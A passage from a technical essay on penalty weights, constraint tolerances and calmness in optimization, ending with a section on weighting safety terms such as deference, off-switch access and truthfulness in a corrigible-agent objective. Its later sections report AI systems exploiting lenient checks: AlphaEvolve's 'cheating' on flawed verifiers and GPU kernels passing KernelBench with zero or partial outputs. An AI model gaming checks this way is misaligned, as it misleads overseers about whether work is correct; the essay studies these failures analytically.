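| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 4.36 | 2.1 |

The multiplier is most misleading for the tightest caps. Near x = 0 the cosine is almost flat, so loosening the cap slightly barely improves the objective, and the multiplier is close to zero. But the option at 90 degrees still improves the objective by nearly a full unit, and the penalty has to outweigh that improvement.

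When returns increase without end, there may be no global threshold. In one of Dolgopolik's examples, rewritten as a reward, the limit is 0 and an agent that exceeds it by x gains x² + 2x. The gain per unit of violation is x + 2, so the local threshold is 2, but the gain per unit has no upper bound. Even at a weight of 100, any violation above 98 raises the penalized reward, although smaller ones lower it. At a weight of exactly 2, the local threshold, the penalized gain is x², so even the smallest violation raises the penalized reward. This can't happen at a finite global threshold, where an infeasible option can at most tie with the best feasible one.

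### Options the optimizer has yet to find

The threshold weight can also rise when an optimizer discovers an option that the designer didn't know about. Suppose that the agent at the reservoir finds a way to earn 60 with a violation of 1. This option gains 60 − 32 = 28 for one unit of violation, so w* rises from 6 to 28. A weight of 20 was more than three times the old threshold, but the agent now breaks the limit because the new option scores 60 − 20 = 40 and the best feasible choice scores 32.

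The shadow price is still 6, and nothing else near the limit shows that a larger weight is needed. The bound computed from a point with slack also fails. If the designer knows that no option earns more than 60 and uses drawing nothing as the point with slack, the bound is 60/4 = 15, about half the weight needed. The bound fails because it relies on convexity, which a single isolated option is enough to break.

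The maximum in the formula should therefore cover only the options that a particular optimizer can find. At a weight of 20, a weaker optimizer that never finds the new option satisfies the constraint because its threshold is 6, while a stronger optimizer that finds the option violates it because its threshold is 28. A successful test on the weaker optimizer shows that none of the options it found gained more than 20 per unit of violation, but gives no evidence about the options it didn't find.

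A stronger search can also lower the threshold. New infeasible options can raise w* but never lower it. A better feasible option raises R*, which lowers w* or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the agent also discovers a permitted way to earn 40. The option that earns 60 now gains 20 per unit, so w* drops from 28 to 20. If the option that earns 60 were unavailable, w* would drop further, to 2, the gain per unit from drawing 8. If greater skill doubles every reward, permitted or not, it also doubles w*.

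A designer who can't list the options can still get a bound from a ceiling on the reward. If no option earns more than 60, then a violation of at least 1 gains at most 28 per unit, and a violation of at least 0.1 gains at most 280 per unit. To cover the smallest violations, the designer needs a separate argument that a tiny violation can't bring a large reward.

Even with a complete description of the problem, the smallest adequate weight can be hard to compute. *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (2026) considers solvers that return random samples, with better solutions more likely, rather than the exact optimum. For these solvers, the adequate weight depends on both the problem and the solver's distribution of outputs. According to a theorem in the paper, finding the smallest such weight is NP-hard, even to within a constant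 error, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The paper's practical method approximates the weight from above.

### Violations that escape the penalty

Suppose the penalty applies only when an inspector catches a violation, which happens with fixed probability p, and the agent maximizes its expected score. The threshold then rises in proportion, to w*/p, as it did with the meter that registered only half of any excess. When p is 0.1, the threshold is 60 in the reservoir example and 280 with the extra option that earns 60.

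The calculation changes if the agent can influence the chance of detection. Suppose that it can draw its excess water through either of two pipes, and that inspectors catch 18% of violations at one and 2% at the other. The average is 10%, which suggests a weight of 60. At that weight, however, a unit drawn through the poorly inspected pipe has an expected penalty of only 1.2. The agent uses that pipe and draws 8.8. The weight it would take to stop this is 6/0.02 = 300. In general, each option's violation has to be multiplied by its own chance of detection:

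w* = the largest value of (R(x) − R*) / (p(x) v(x)).

As with the unmetered pipe, no weight is large enough if some option has a chance of zero and earns more than R*.

The threshold can be infinite when an inspector mostly misses small violations, even if the inspector would catch every large one. If the chance of detecting a violation v is v/6, it rises from zero at the limit to certainty at a violation of 6. The penalty for a detected violation, w × v, has a kink at the limit, but the expected penalty, w × v × v/6, is a squared penalty and has no kink there. The agent therefore exceeds the limit by 18/(3 + w), which is about 0.29 at a weight of 60 and positive at every finite weight.

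### Limits that no finite weight can enforce

Perfect detection doesn't guarantee a finite threshold either. According to the survey *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025), kinked penalties have one "under mild conditions". Here is a problem that fails to meet them:

maximize x subject to x² ≤ 0.

The only feasible choice is x = 0, with a reward of 0. Since the violation is x², the penalized score is x − wx², which is highest at

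x = 1/(2w).

The agent chooses 0.01 at a weight of 50 and 0.0001 at a weight of 5,000. No finite weight makes it choose 0, because the gain per unit of violation in the ratio formula is x/x² = 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks.

The penalty here is a hinge, with a kink where the measured quantity x² passes its limit. But x² is flat at x = 0, so the penalty is quadratic in the agent's choice x. If the designer wrote the same limit as |x| ≤ 0, the gain per unit of violation would be 1 for every positive x, and the threshold would be 1. So the threshold can depend on how the designer measures a violation, even when the feasible choices are the same.

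A sufficient condition in *The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) requires that, from every infeasible point near the feasible set, the violation falls in some direction at or above a fixed positive rate. The violation |x| meets this condition because it falls at a rate of 1. Constraints like x² ≤ 0 are excluded because x² falls at a rate of 2|x|, which approaches zero as x approaches 0.

The problem is convex, but no x satisfies x² < 0, so Slater's condition fails and there is no multiplier. We can also see this from how the optimal value V changes as the limit is relaxed. If the limit is b instead of 0, the agent can reach x = √b, so V(b) = √b. The slope of this curve is 5 at b = 0.01, 50 at b = 0.0001 and infinite at b = 0.

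### Calmness

This problem lacks a property called *calmness*. A problem is calm at its best feasible choice x* if there are a number a and a distance r such that, however much the designer loosens the limit, no option within r of x* earns more than R(x*) plus a times the amount of loosening. In the x² ≤ 0 problem, loosening the limit by 0.0001 gains 0.01, which is 100 times the loosening. This ratio grows without bound as the loosening shrinks, so no a is large enough.

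Burke (1991), in *Calmness and Exact Penalization*, proved that a problem is calm if and only if its local threshold weight is finite. Specifically, the problem is calm with constant a and distance r if and only if x* is the best option within r under a hinge penalty of weight a. For example, in the cosine problem with a cap of 0.5, a constant of 1 corresponds to a distance of 30 degrees.

The main idea of the proof is that any option with violation v becomes feasible if the designer loosens the limit by v. Calmness then implies that the option gains at most a × v, which is the amount a penalty of weight a subtracts. Conversely, suppose the penalty cancels every nearby gain. An option that becomes feasible when the limit loosens by u has a violation of at most u, so it gains at most a × u.

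Calmness goes back to Rockafellar and first appeared in work by Clarke, who showed that, under some conditions, it implies a finite local threshold. Burke later proved the converse and showed that the constants match. Jiao and colleagues then proved a global version, in which the bound on the gain must hold for all options, not only those near x*.

Burke showed that, under fairly weak conditions, if a problem has finitely many limits and isn't calm, an arbitrarily small change to those limits can make it calm. The changed problem has a finite local threshold, but that threshold may be impractically large. For example, changing the limit in x² ≤ 0 to 0.00000001 gives a threshold of 5,000.

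### A sufficient weight from the steepness of the reward

Calmness depends on how much the agent gains when the limit loosens, which a designer may not know. Clarke found a sufficient weight that depends only on how steep the reward is. Suppose the penalty is w times the *distance* from x to the nearest feasible option, and the reward never changes by more than L (its Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance. Then a weight of L is enough to keep the best feasible choice optimal, and any larger weight makes every infeasible option strictly worse than that choice. The feasible set can have any shape, and the problem needn't be convex. Clarke's result for larger weights required the feasible set to include its boundary, but Ye (2011), in *Exact Penalty Principle*, removed that requirement.

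Suppose an agent is at an infeasible option a distance d from the nearest feasible one. Moving there lowers its reward by at most L × d and removes a penalty of w × d. If w is larger than L, the move always increases the agent's reward minus penalty.

In the reservoir, if the agent can draw at most 20, the slope of the reward is never steeper than 10 in either direction, so Clarke's condition gives a sufficient weight of 10. The true threshold is 6. In the cosine problem, the slope of cos x is never steeper than 1, so a weight of 1 is enough to make the cap hold globally when penalizing the distance past 30 degrees, measured in radians. The true threshold for that penalty is about 0.83.

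But as Ye points out, the distance to the feasible set is usually difficult to compute. Designers mostly charge for a measured violation, such as sin x − 0.5, and a small measured violation can hide a long distance. An *error bound* rules this out. It is a constant κ such that

distance to the nearest feasible option ≤ κ × measured violation.

If an error bound holds everywhere, any weight of at least L × κ is sufficient, by a theorem in *Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026). In the cosine problem, the worst case is again x = 90 degrees. It lies 1.047 radians from the nearest feasible option and has a measured violation of 0.5, so κ is about 2.09. Since L is 1, a weight of 2.09 is enough, about a fifth more than the true threshold of 1.732.

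If the error bound holds only near the solution, the guarantee is only local. Burke derived this version from Clarke's theorem, and *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach* (2026) gives both the local and global versions. In the cosine problem, the slope of cos x near 30 degrees is about 0.5 and κ is about 1.155, so the local threshold is their product, 0.577. A designer who computed the slope and κ only near 30 degrees would choose a weight that fails globally.

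The x² ≤ 0 problem has no error bound. The distance is |x| and the measured violation is x², so κ would have to be at least 1/|x| for every nonzero x, however small.

### When the choices have no bounds

Suppose the agent's choices lie in a bounded region that includes its edges, and the reward and the violation are continuous. Dolgopolik proved that if every best feasible choice has a finite local threshold, then there is also a finite global threshold, though it may be much larger, as in the cosine problem. Dolgopolik also gave an example showing that this can fail when the choices are unbounded.

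In the example, the limit is 0. The measured violation rises to 1 at x = 1, then falls as 1/x. The reward also falls, but more slowly, roughly as 1/√x. The local threshold is 1, but far from the limit the gain per unit of measured violation is about √x, which has no upper bound. At any whole-number weight w of 2 or more, the agent's best choice is x = 4w². Raising the weight from 2 to 10 therefore moves the agent from x = 16 to x = 400, further from the feasible choices. The measured violation falls from 1/16 to 1/400, so a designer who watched only that number would think the larger weight was working.

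For problems with finitely many variables, Dolgopolik excludes such cases by also requiring the best choices under the penalty to stay within a bounded region as the weight grows. Given a mild form of continuity, a finite global threshold exists if and only if this requirement holds and every best feasible choice has a finite local threshold.

Even when the reward is bounded above, there may be no finite threshold weight. In an example from Jiao and colleagues, again rewritten as a reward, the agent chooses two numbers x and y and earns −e^(xy), which is always below zero. The constraint is x = 0 and the violation is |x|, so every feasible choice earns −1. If the agent takes x = 0.001 and y = −10,000, it earns almost 0, a gain of nearly 1 for a violation of 0.001. A smaller x with a proportionally more negative y gives an even higher gain per unit of violation. The penalty has its kink, and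 |x| is exactly the distance to the feasible set. No finite weight is enough because y is not penalized and can magnify the effect of any violation, however small.

Changing the shape of the penalty sometimes makes the threshold weight finite. Jiao and colleagues study problems whose rewards and limits can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. If the reward is bounded above, some power of the violation, with an exponent of at most 1, gives an exact penalty if and only if the gain over R* goes to zero whenever the violation does. This approach also works for x² ≤ 0, where the square root of the violation is |x| and a weight above 1 is enough. It doesn't work for −e^(xy), because the agent can gain nearly 1 from arbitrarily small violations. The slope of a square root also grows without bound near zero violation, which is awkward for software that uses derivatives.

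When the reward has no upper bound, the penalty may need a second term that grows fast enough to offset the reward far from the limit. Suppose the reward is x² + y² and the violation is x² + y⁴, so only (0, 0) is feasible. Near zero, an agent that changes only y gains y² for a violation of y⁴, so no weight on the violation alone is enough. Penalizing the square root of the violation fixes this, but when only x changes, that penalty grows like |x| while the reward grows like x². Jiao and colleagues show that the sum of the violation and its square root gives an exact penalty at any weight above 1.

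Problems with infinitely many variables, such as choosing a whole path over time, need stronger conditions, because finite local thresholds and bounded choices no longer guarantee a finite global threshold. In the 2025 paper, Dolgopolik recovers a guarantee for *well-posed* problems, in which any sequence of options whose violation approaches zero and whose reward approaches R* also approaches the set of best feasible choices. For these problems, the penalty is exact if and only if the best penalized score approaches R* as the weight grows, the penalized problem has a best choice at every large enough weight, and one weight and one radius work locally at all the best feasible choices. The reward −e^(xy) shows why a common weight is needed. Every point with x = 0 is a best feasible choice with a finite local threshold of |y|, so no single weight is large enough for all of them.

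## How optimizers use slack and numerical tolerance

By complementary slackness, an agent that would gain from a looser limit leaves no slack below the limit it has. Because meters are imprecise and computers round their numbers, designers often set a *tolerance*, an excess over the limit that they accept without penalty. The agent has the same reason to use all of the tolerance, so its effective limit is the stated limit plus the tolerance.

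### What a tolerance is worth

Suppose the owner of the reservoir starts charging only when the agent draws more than 4 + δ, where δ is the tolerance. The penalty becomes w × max(0, x − 4 − δ). Between 4 and 4 + δ, extra water still adds almost 6 per unit to the reward and costs nothing. The agent therefore goes to 4 + δ, and stops there if w is at least 6 − δ, the marginal reward at that point. Its gain over the original 32 is

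6δ − δ²/2,

which is 2.875 at δ = 0.5. A larger weight doesn't help. At w = 6,000 the agent still draws 4.5, because the penalty there is zero.

A tolerance of δ gains the agent as much as loosening the limit by δ, which is about λ* × δ when δ is small. In the two-reservoir problem, a tolerance of 0.5 gains the agent 2.875 at the first reservoir, where the shadow price is 6, but only 0.875 at the second, where it is 2. If the owner instead allows a total excess of 1 across both reservoirs, the agent uses all of it at the first, for a gain of 5.5. A limit on an average, as in some language-model training, also lets the optimizer concentrate the excess where it gains the most.

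When the shadow price is zero, as with a limit of 12, the agent gains nothing from a tolerance of any size. A designer who tests a tolerance on such a case will see that the agent doesn't use it, and may wrongly conclude that it is harmless elsewhere.

### Fixed charges that leak in optimization software

Optimization software needs tolerances because computers store most numbers only approximately, so rounding alone can push a correct solution slightly past a limit. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, shows what can go wrong with this pair of conditions:

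x ≤ 10⁶y, where y must be 0 or 1.

Suppose x is a factory's output and y is 1 if the factory is open, which incurs a fixed charge, and 0 if it is closed. Then x can be as large as a million when y is 1 but can't be positive when y is 0. The large constant, again called M, is now part of the limit on x instead of multiplying a penalty.

By default, the solver accepts any value of y within 10⁻⁵ of an integer. A value of 0.0000099999 therefore counts as 0, but it lets x reach 9.999. The factory makes almost ten units, while the model's cost includes only about a hundred-thousandth of the fixed charge. Another page of Gurobi's manual, *IntegralityFocus*, calls this a *trickle flow*.

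When the solver treats a slightly positive y as zero, x can be as large as M times the tolerance. If the modeller knows that output will never exceed 1,000, the constraint x ≤ 10³y is sufficient, and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ it limits this error to about 0.01. A larger M looks harmless because it gives the same solutions in exact arithmetic.

The shadow price shows why a small tolerance on y can matter. Suppose each unit of output earns 50. Raising y by some amount permits M times that amount of extra output, so relaxing y is worth 50 × M per unit, ignoring the fixed charge. With M = 10⁶ that is 50 million, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is worth about 500. With M = 10³ the same tolerance is worth about 0.5. *Big M and Integrality Tolerance* (2018), a blog post on operations research, gives a more extreme case in which M is 10¹⁰ and y is 10⁻⁶, so a closed warehouse can ship 10,000 units.

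Gurobi's tolerances are also absolute, so they stay the same whatever units the modeller chooses. For example, if a model requires x ≥ 10⁶y and y ≥ 0, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on y lets x fall to −1. If the modeller measures y in thousandths, x can only fall to −0.001. Splitting the factor of 10⁶ into six steps of 10 removes the large coefficient, but Gurobi warns that a solution with x = −1 may still pass.

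*Big M and Integrality Tolerance* explains why setting the tolerance to zero, a common suggestion, can make results worse. Rounding may prevent the solver from making every whole-number variable exact, so it may return a worse solution or report that a solvable problem has no solution. Gurobi has a setting that puts more effort into finding solutions that remain nearly feasible after rounding, but it slows the solver somewhat and doesn't always work. Modellers can also drop the big-M constant and state the rule directly, as "if y = 0, then x = 0", though the solver often takes longer.

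### Do optimizers use the whole tolerance?

The agent at the reservoir uses all of its tolerance because the tolerance is part of the objective it maximizes. Real solvers may not use all of theirs. Gurobi says its solver can accept slightly infeasible solutions but "will not explicitly search for such solutions". However, Gurobi's page on trickle flows describes solutions that "exploit integrality tolerances".

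Both descriptions fit the way such solvers usually work. They begin by letting y take any value between 0 and 1. The fixed charge then pushes y down as far as the limit allows, to x/M. If it is worth producing only 3 units, y is 0.000003, which the solver accepts as 0. The solution has then used 30% of the tolerance, although the solver didn't search for a way to use it. If it is worth producing 50 units, y is 0.00005, which is too large to count as 0, so the solver considers y = 0 and y = 1 as separate cases. It doesn't then look for a solution that produces the 9.999 units the tolerance would have permitted. At most 9.999 units can leak in this example, and the actual amount depends on where the solution falls.

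Other solvers seem to use their tolerances more. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, warn that nonlinear solvers can tend to exploit feasibility tolerances to improve the objective. They give no figures, but one of their problems allows a rough measurement because AI systems have attempted it under both strict and tolerant checks.

The task is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii have the largest possible sum. OpenEvolve, an open-source system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the better versions, accepts overlaps of up to 10⁻⁶ and lets circles stick out of the square by the same amount. We can work out what full use of this tolerance is worth. Take a strictly valid packing, stretch it about its centre by a factor of 1 + 10⁻⁶, and add half of 10⁻⁶ to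 every radius. The result just passes the check. Stretching adds about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ to the sum of the radii and the enlarged circles add 13 × 10⁻⁶, for a total gain of about 0.0000156. (At the optimum, the shadow prices of all these limits therefore add up to about 15.6.)

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning on this task to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. The best of its three runs scored 2.6359857 under the tolerant check. Its best strictly valid packing scores 2.63598308, so the run gained about 0.0000026 from the tolerance, a sixth of the gain available. The other two runs gained almost nothing. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used the same tolerance and could make its packing strictly valid by cutting every radius by 10⁻⁸, so the overlaps were at most 2% of what the check allowed.

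So these systems used much less than the full tolerance. One likely reason is that the record-setting program from *ThetaEvolve* gave the exact limits to a standard solver, so it was not searching for solutions at the edge of the tolerance. The reservoir calculation gives the point a perfect optimizer of the tolerant problem would reach, but other optimizers can stop well short of it.

Using even part of the tolerance can decide a record, because the full tolerance can raise a score by about sixty times the 0.00000024 difference between the two systems' strict scores. A tolerant check can also help the search. When Lange and colleagues ran their system against the strict check from the start, it needed more attempts and reached 2.6359777, compared with 2.6359828 when they searched with the tolerance and shrank the circles afterwards.

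### AI-written code that passes inside the tolerance

In the packing problem, the tolerance was tiny compared with the circles. A tolerance larger than the quantity being tested can do much more damage. This happened with KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench compares a kernel's output with a reference program's and measures the kernel's speed. For 16-bit numbers, each output may differ from the correct value by up to 0.01 plus 1% of that value.

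Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested five model configurations on 60 of the benchmark's problems. On 4 of the 60, the correct outputs are so small that a kernel that returns only zeros passes. One of the four is a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the tolerance.

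Two kernels in their results passed this way. One applied the softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers rather than whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a 1.741x speedup, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speedup. The researchers investigated it only because a speedup that large is physically impossible for this kind of operation.

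Agarwal and colleagues point out that both kernels came from ordinary sampling, without any optimization against the score, so neither shows that a model was looking for a way around the check. Picking the fastest kernel that passed was enough to rank a wrong one first. Training could make such kernels more common, and *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers already use KernelBench-style verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning.

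More direct evidence of exploitation comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the problem setup. One flaw was a check that used a discrete approximation of a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere.

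*math discovery at scale*, a first-person account by one of the mathematicians involved, adds that AlphaEvolve was very good at finding exploits, including ones that relied on overly lenient scoring of approximate solutions. One task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it. The first verifier accepted distances that were only nearly equal. Vertices that almost coincide can pass such a check because their distances from any other vertex are nearly the same. Neither account reports how often such exploits occurred.

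To test KernelBench's official check, Du and colleagues inserted 10,303 small faults into correct kernels and kept the 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. The check missed 16.9% of these. It missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of the precision faults, such as adding up numbers in a format with too few digits. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so these percentages don't measure how often models make such mistakes.

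A smaller tolerance catches some, but not all, of what the check misses. Du and colleagues found that, in a hardened version of KernelBench, the tighter tolerance of 0.001 added 4.5 percentage points to the detection rate and four new sets of inputs added 4.0. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that KernelBench's original check accepts 93.7% of a collection of generated kernels, and a version with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts 84.6%. But 1,263 kernels that pass the tighter version still fail the paper's stricter verifier. One kernel passed at both tolerances with a speedup of 4.04 times because it reused the same output storage from one call to the next.

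### What a safety margin costs

A designer who needs a tolerance but wants to protect the original limit usually adds a safety margin, tightening the limit by the size of the expected error. Suppose the reservoir's owner has to allow a tolerance of 0.5. If the stated limit is 3.5 instead of 4, an agent that uses the whole tolerance draws exactly 4, as much as a strict limit of 4 would allow.

The margin does have a cost if the error it guards against doesn't occur. An agent that stays at 3.5 earns 28.875 instead of 32. In general, a margin of m costs

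6m + m²/2,

which is 3.125 at m = 0.5. This is slightly more than λ* × m. Margins therefore cost most at the limits where tolerances are most valuable.

When the error is random, the designer also has to choose how reliably the agent's true draw should stay within 4. Suppose the meter's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. A margin of 0.33 keeps the true draw within 4 on 95% of days and lowers the reward by about 2.0. A margin of 0.62 keeps it within 4 on 99.9% of days and lowers the reward by about 3.9.

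That calculation assumes the agent can't influence the error. If the agent can choose among several pipes whose meters read between 0 and 0.5 too low, the margin has to cover the largest error, 0.5, rather than the average.

In packing problems, a margin worsens the objective very little. In the 26-circle problem, a margin of 10⁻⁸ on every constraint worsens it by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Berthold and colleagues lowered their solvers' tolerance from the usual 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ for most runs and tightened the constraints enough to absorb an error of that size. They then adjusted the solutions with high-precision arithmetic to remove the leftover margin. They needed this precision because some of their improvements on earlier records were about as small as the usual tolerance.

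*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) also shrinks the solution slightly and checks it with zero tolerance. Its checker shares no code with the solver, to keep the language model from gaming the evaluation.

A margin only works if there is room inside the limit, and in the GPU benchmarks there may be very little. The ideal error is zero, but correct kernels also make rounding errors, so a strict enough test rejects them too. *MKEvolve* (2026) shows the dilemma for two components of language models, each tested with correct versions and with deliberate bugs:

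| Component | Tolerance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention block | 0.001 | Rejects every correct output |
| Attention block | 0.01 | Misses 2 of 5 bugs |
| Feed-forward block | 0.01 | Rejects every correct output |
| Feed-forward block | 0.1 | Misses 2 of 6 bugs |

The tolerance that correct kernels need also depends on the inputs. For one operation, *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) found that correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on unusual, nearly degenerate ones. A single tolerance wide enough for both is twenty times wider than the ordinary inputs require. The same difficulty arose when Du and colleagues reconstructed a published test that used extreme inputs. Their reconstruction rejected correct kernels 107 times.

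Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the check to measure error relative to the correct output. An output passes their main test if the overall size of its error is less than 2% of the overall size of the correct output. An output of all zeros then has an error of 100%, however small the correct numbers are.

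## Proofs and tests of weights on safety terms in AI objectives

A designer who wants an AI system to put safety before its task can compare options on safety alone and use task reward only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic* order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. But most training methods need a single number to maximize, so designers usually substitute a weighted sum in which the weight on safety is so large that task reward can never outweigh it. This again raises the question of what threshold the weight must exceed.

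### Building a priority order from finite weights

*Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes a standard method in operations research for weighting objectives. With m objectives in order of priority, objective i gets the weight M^(m−i), where M is a large constant. For five objectives and M = 11, the weights are 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1.

If every objective is a whole number from 0 to 10, these weights reproduce the priority order exactly. Losing one point on the first objective lowers the total by 14,641, and the other four together can raise it by at most 10 × 1,464 = 14,640. The recipe requires that the scores have a maximum and that the smallest loss is a whole point. If the first objective could fall by half a point, the total would drop by only about 7,320, and gains on the lower objectives could outweigh that. A smaller M can work in practice.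 In the scheduling tests, M = 2 was enough for every instance that the solver finished in time. Electricity grid operators similarly set higher penalties for the more important limits in their dispatch software.

### Five terms for an agent with an off switch

Nayebi proposes a way to do this for AI agents in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In Nayebi's one-round game, the agent can carry out an action at once, wait for a human to approve or refuse it, or shut itself down. It also sends the human a message. Each side may see things that the other does not.

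The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms:

| Weight | Term | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α₁ | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down |
| α₂ | Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as it would be had the agent done nothing, and as low as −1 otherwise |
| α₃ | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| α₄ | Low impact | 0 if the move leaves the prospects of a list of other goals unchanged, and as low as −1 otherwise |
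| α₅ | Task reward | Between −B and B |

The weights must fall from α₁ to α₅ and also satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) α₅

Here c_min is the value of the low-impact term for the mildest possible violation. The paper gives its range as −1 up to but not including 0, but the guarantee holds only if c_min is the negative value closest to zero that the term can take. Nayebi proves that when the conditions hold, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, makes only true statements and has no measured impact. Among the options that meet these requirements, it picks the one with the highest task reward.

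Each condition sets a threshold weight of the kind the ratio formula gives. This threshold is the largest possible gain from the lower-priority terms divided by the smallest unweighted penalty for a violation.

The low-impact condition is the simplest because only task reward ranks below it. Task reward can rise by at most 2B, from −B to B, and the mildest violation lowers the low-impact term by |c_min|, so the threshold for α₄ is 2Bα₅/|c_min|.

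A lie lowers the truthfulness term by 2, from +1 to −1. It might raise the low-impact term by 1 and task reward by 2B, for a total gain of α₄ + 2Bα₅, so the threshold for α₃ is half of that gain. Failing to wait also lowers its own term by 2 and might raise the truthfulness, low-impact and task reward terms, so the threshold for α₁ is half of 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. Switch access has no condition of its own because waiting never disables the switch, so an agent that always waits already has the best possible score on that term.

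Suppose B = 1, α₅ = 1 and |c_min| = 0.1. Then α₄ must exceed 20, so 21 is enough. The second condition requires α₃ to exceed only 11.5, but the ordering requires it to exceed 21, so α₃ can be 22 and α₂ can be 23. α₁ must exceed 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5, so it can be 34. The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 therefore satisfy every condition. If |c_min| is 0.001 instead, α₄ must exceed 2,000.

### Why the reward needs a ceiling and the violation a floor

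If task reward is unbounded, so is the numerator of the ratio. In a January 2026 talk on the paper, Nayebi objects on these grounds to an earlier proposal to attach a finite penalty to resisting shutdown, since a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty.

If violations can be arbitrarily small, so can the denominator, and the third condition again gives no finite weight. The condition is cautious because it allows for the mildest violation earning the full 2B. If a designer could show that impact never earns more than g units of task reward per unit, any α₄ above gα₅ would be enough, even with no smallest violation.

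The floor can easily be very low in Nayebi's design. The low-impact term averages the change in *expected* value over all the goals on the list. With 100 goals, a move that is certain to ruin one and doesn't affect the others scores −0.01, so α₄ must exceed 200. If the move has only a one-in-ten chance of ruining that goal, it scores −0.001 and the threshold rises to 2,000. A longer list covers more kinds of damage but reduces the penalty for each.

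### When the agent has to learn the terms

An actual agent would have to learn the five terms from data and would not maximize them perfectly. Nayebi therefore proves a bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the agent doesn't wait, tells a lie or has some measured impact:

probability of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × ε

The error ε is the amount by which the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible, plus four times the largest error in the learned total. The gaps Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure how far the weights exceed their thresholds, multiplied by the cost per unit of weight of the smallest violation. For the weights above,

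Δ₁ = 2 × (34 − 33.5) = 1

Δ₂ = 2 × (22 − 11.5) = 21

Δ₃ = 0.1 × (21 − 20) = 0.1

As with a hinge penalty, weights that barely exceed their thresholds give an imperfect optimizer little protection.

| \|c_min\| | Weights | Gaps | Failure probability is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 34, 23, 22, 21, 1 | 1, 21, 0.1 | 11.05ε |
| 0.1 | 72, 42, 41, 40, 1 | 20, 40, 2 | 0.58ε |
| 0.001 | 3,004, 2,003, 2,002, 2,001, 1 | 1, 2,001, 0.001 | 1,001ε |

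With the first set of weights, ε must be below about 0.0009 for the failure probability to be below 1%, while a perfectly behaved agent can score up to 57. Roughly doubling the safety weights cuts the multiplier from 11 to 0.6.

Larger weights can't lower the bound on the failure probability indefinitely, because they also multiply the errors in the terms. Suppose the agent learns each term to within 0.001. The first set of weights adds up to 101, so the total can be wrong by 0.101 and the bound is about 4.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Better weights lower the bound, but no weights bring it below about 240 times the error in each term, which is 0.24 here. This limit is for |c_min| = 0.1, and it is higher when the mildest violation is smaller. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, each term would have to be accurate to about 0.00004.

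That accuracy has to hold in every possible situation. The paper's summary describes learning each term to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem uses the largest error over all histories of the game. A learned truthfulness term could be almost perfect on average and still give one lie a score of +1, so it would not penalize an optimizer for choosing that lie.

### More than one round

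Nayebi extends the result to games with many rounds, where each round's score counts γ times as much as the one before. Every gap must now exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

This allows for the worst case, in which making the safe move now lowers the score in all later rounds. At γ = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 would need gaps above 19,998, but their actual gaps are 1, 21 and 0.1.

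Other weights don't solve the problem. The third gap is always smaller than |c_min| × α₄, while the earlier conditions make the sum of the weights larger than 4.5α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below |c_min|/9. For |c_min| = 0.1, that requires a γ below 0.011, so the agent values the next round about 1% as much as the current one. Even at |c_min| = 1, its largest possible value, γ must be below 0.1.

The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because it contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 0.01, this sum is 10,101 after three rounds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that plans further ahead might still behave safely, but the theorem doesn't cover the long-horizon agents that people worry about most.

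### Objections and replies

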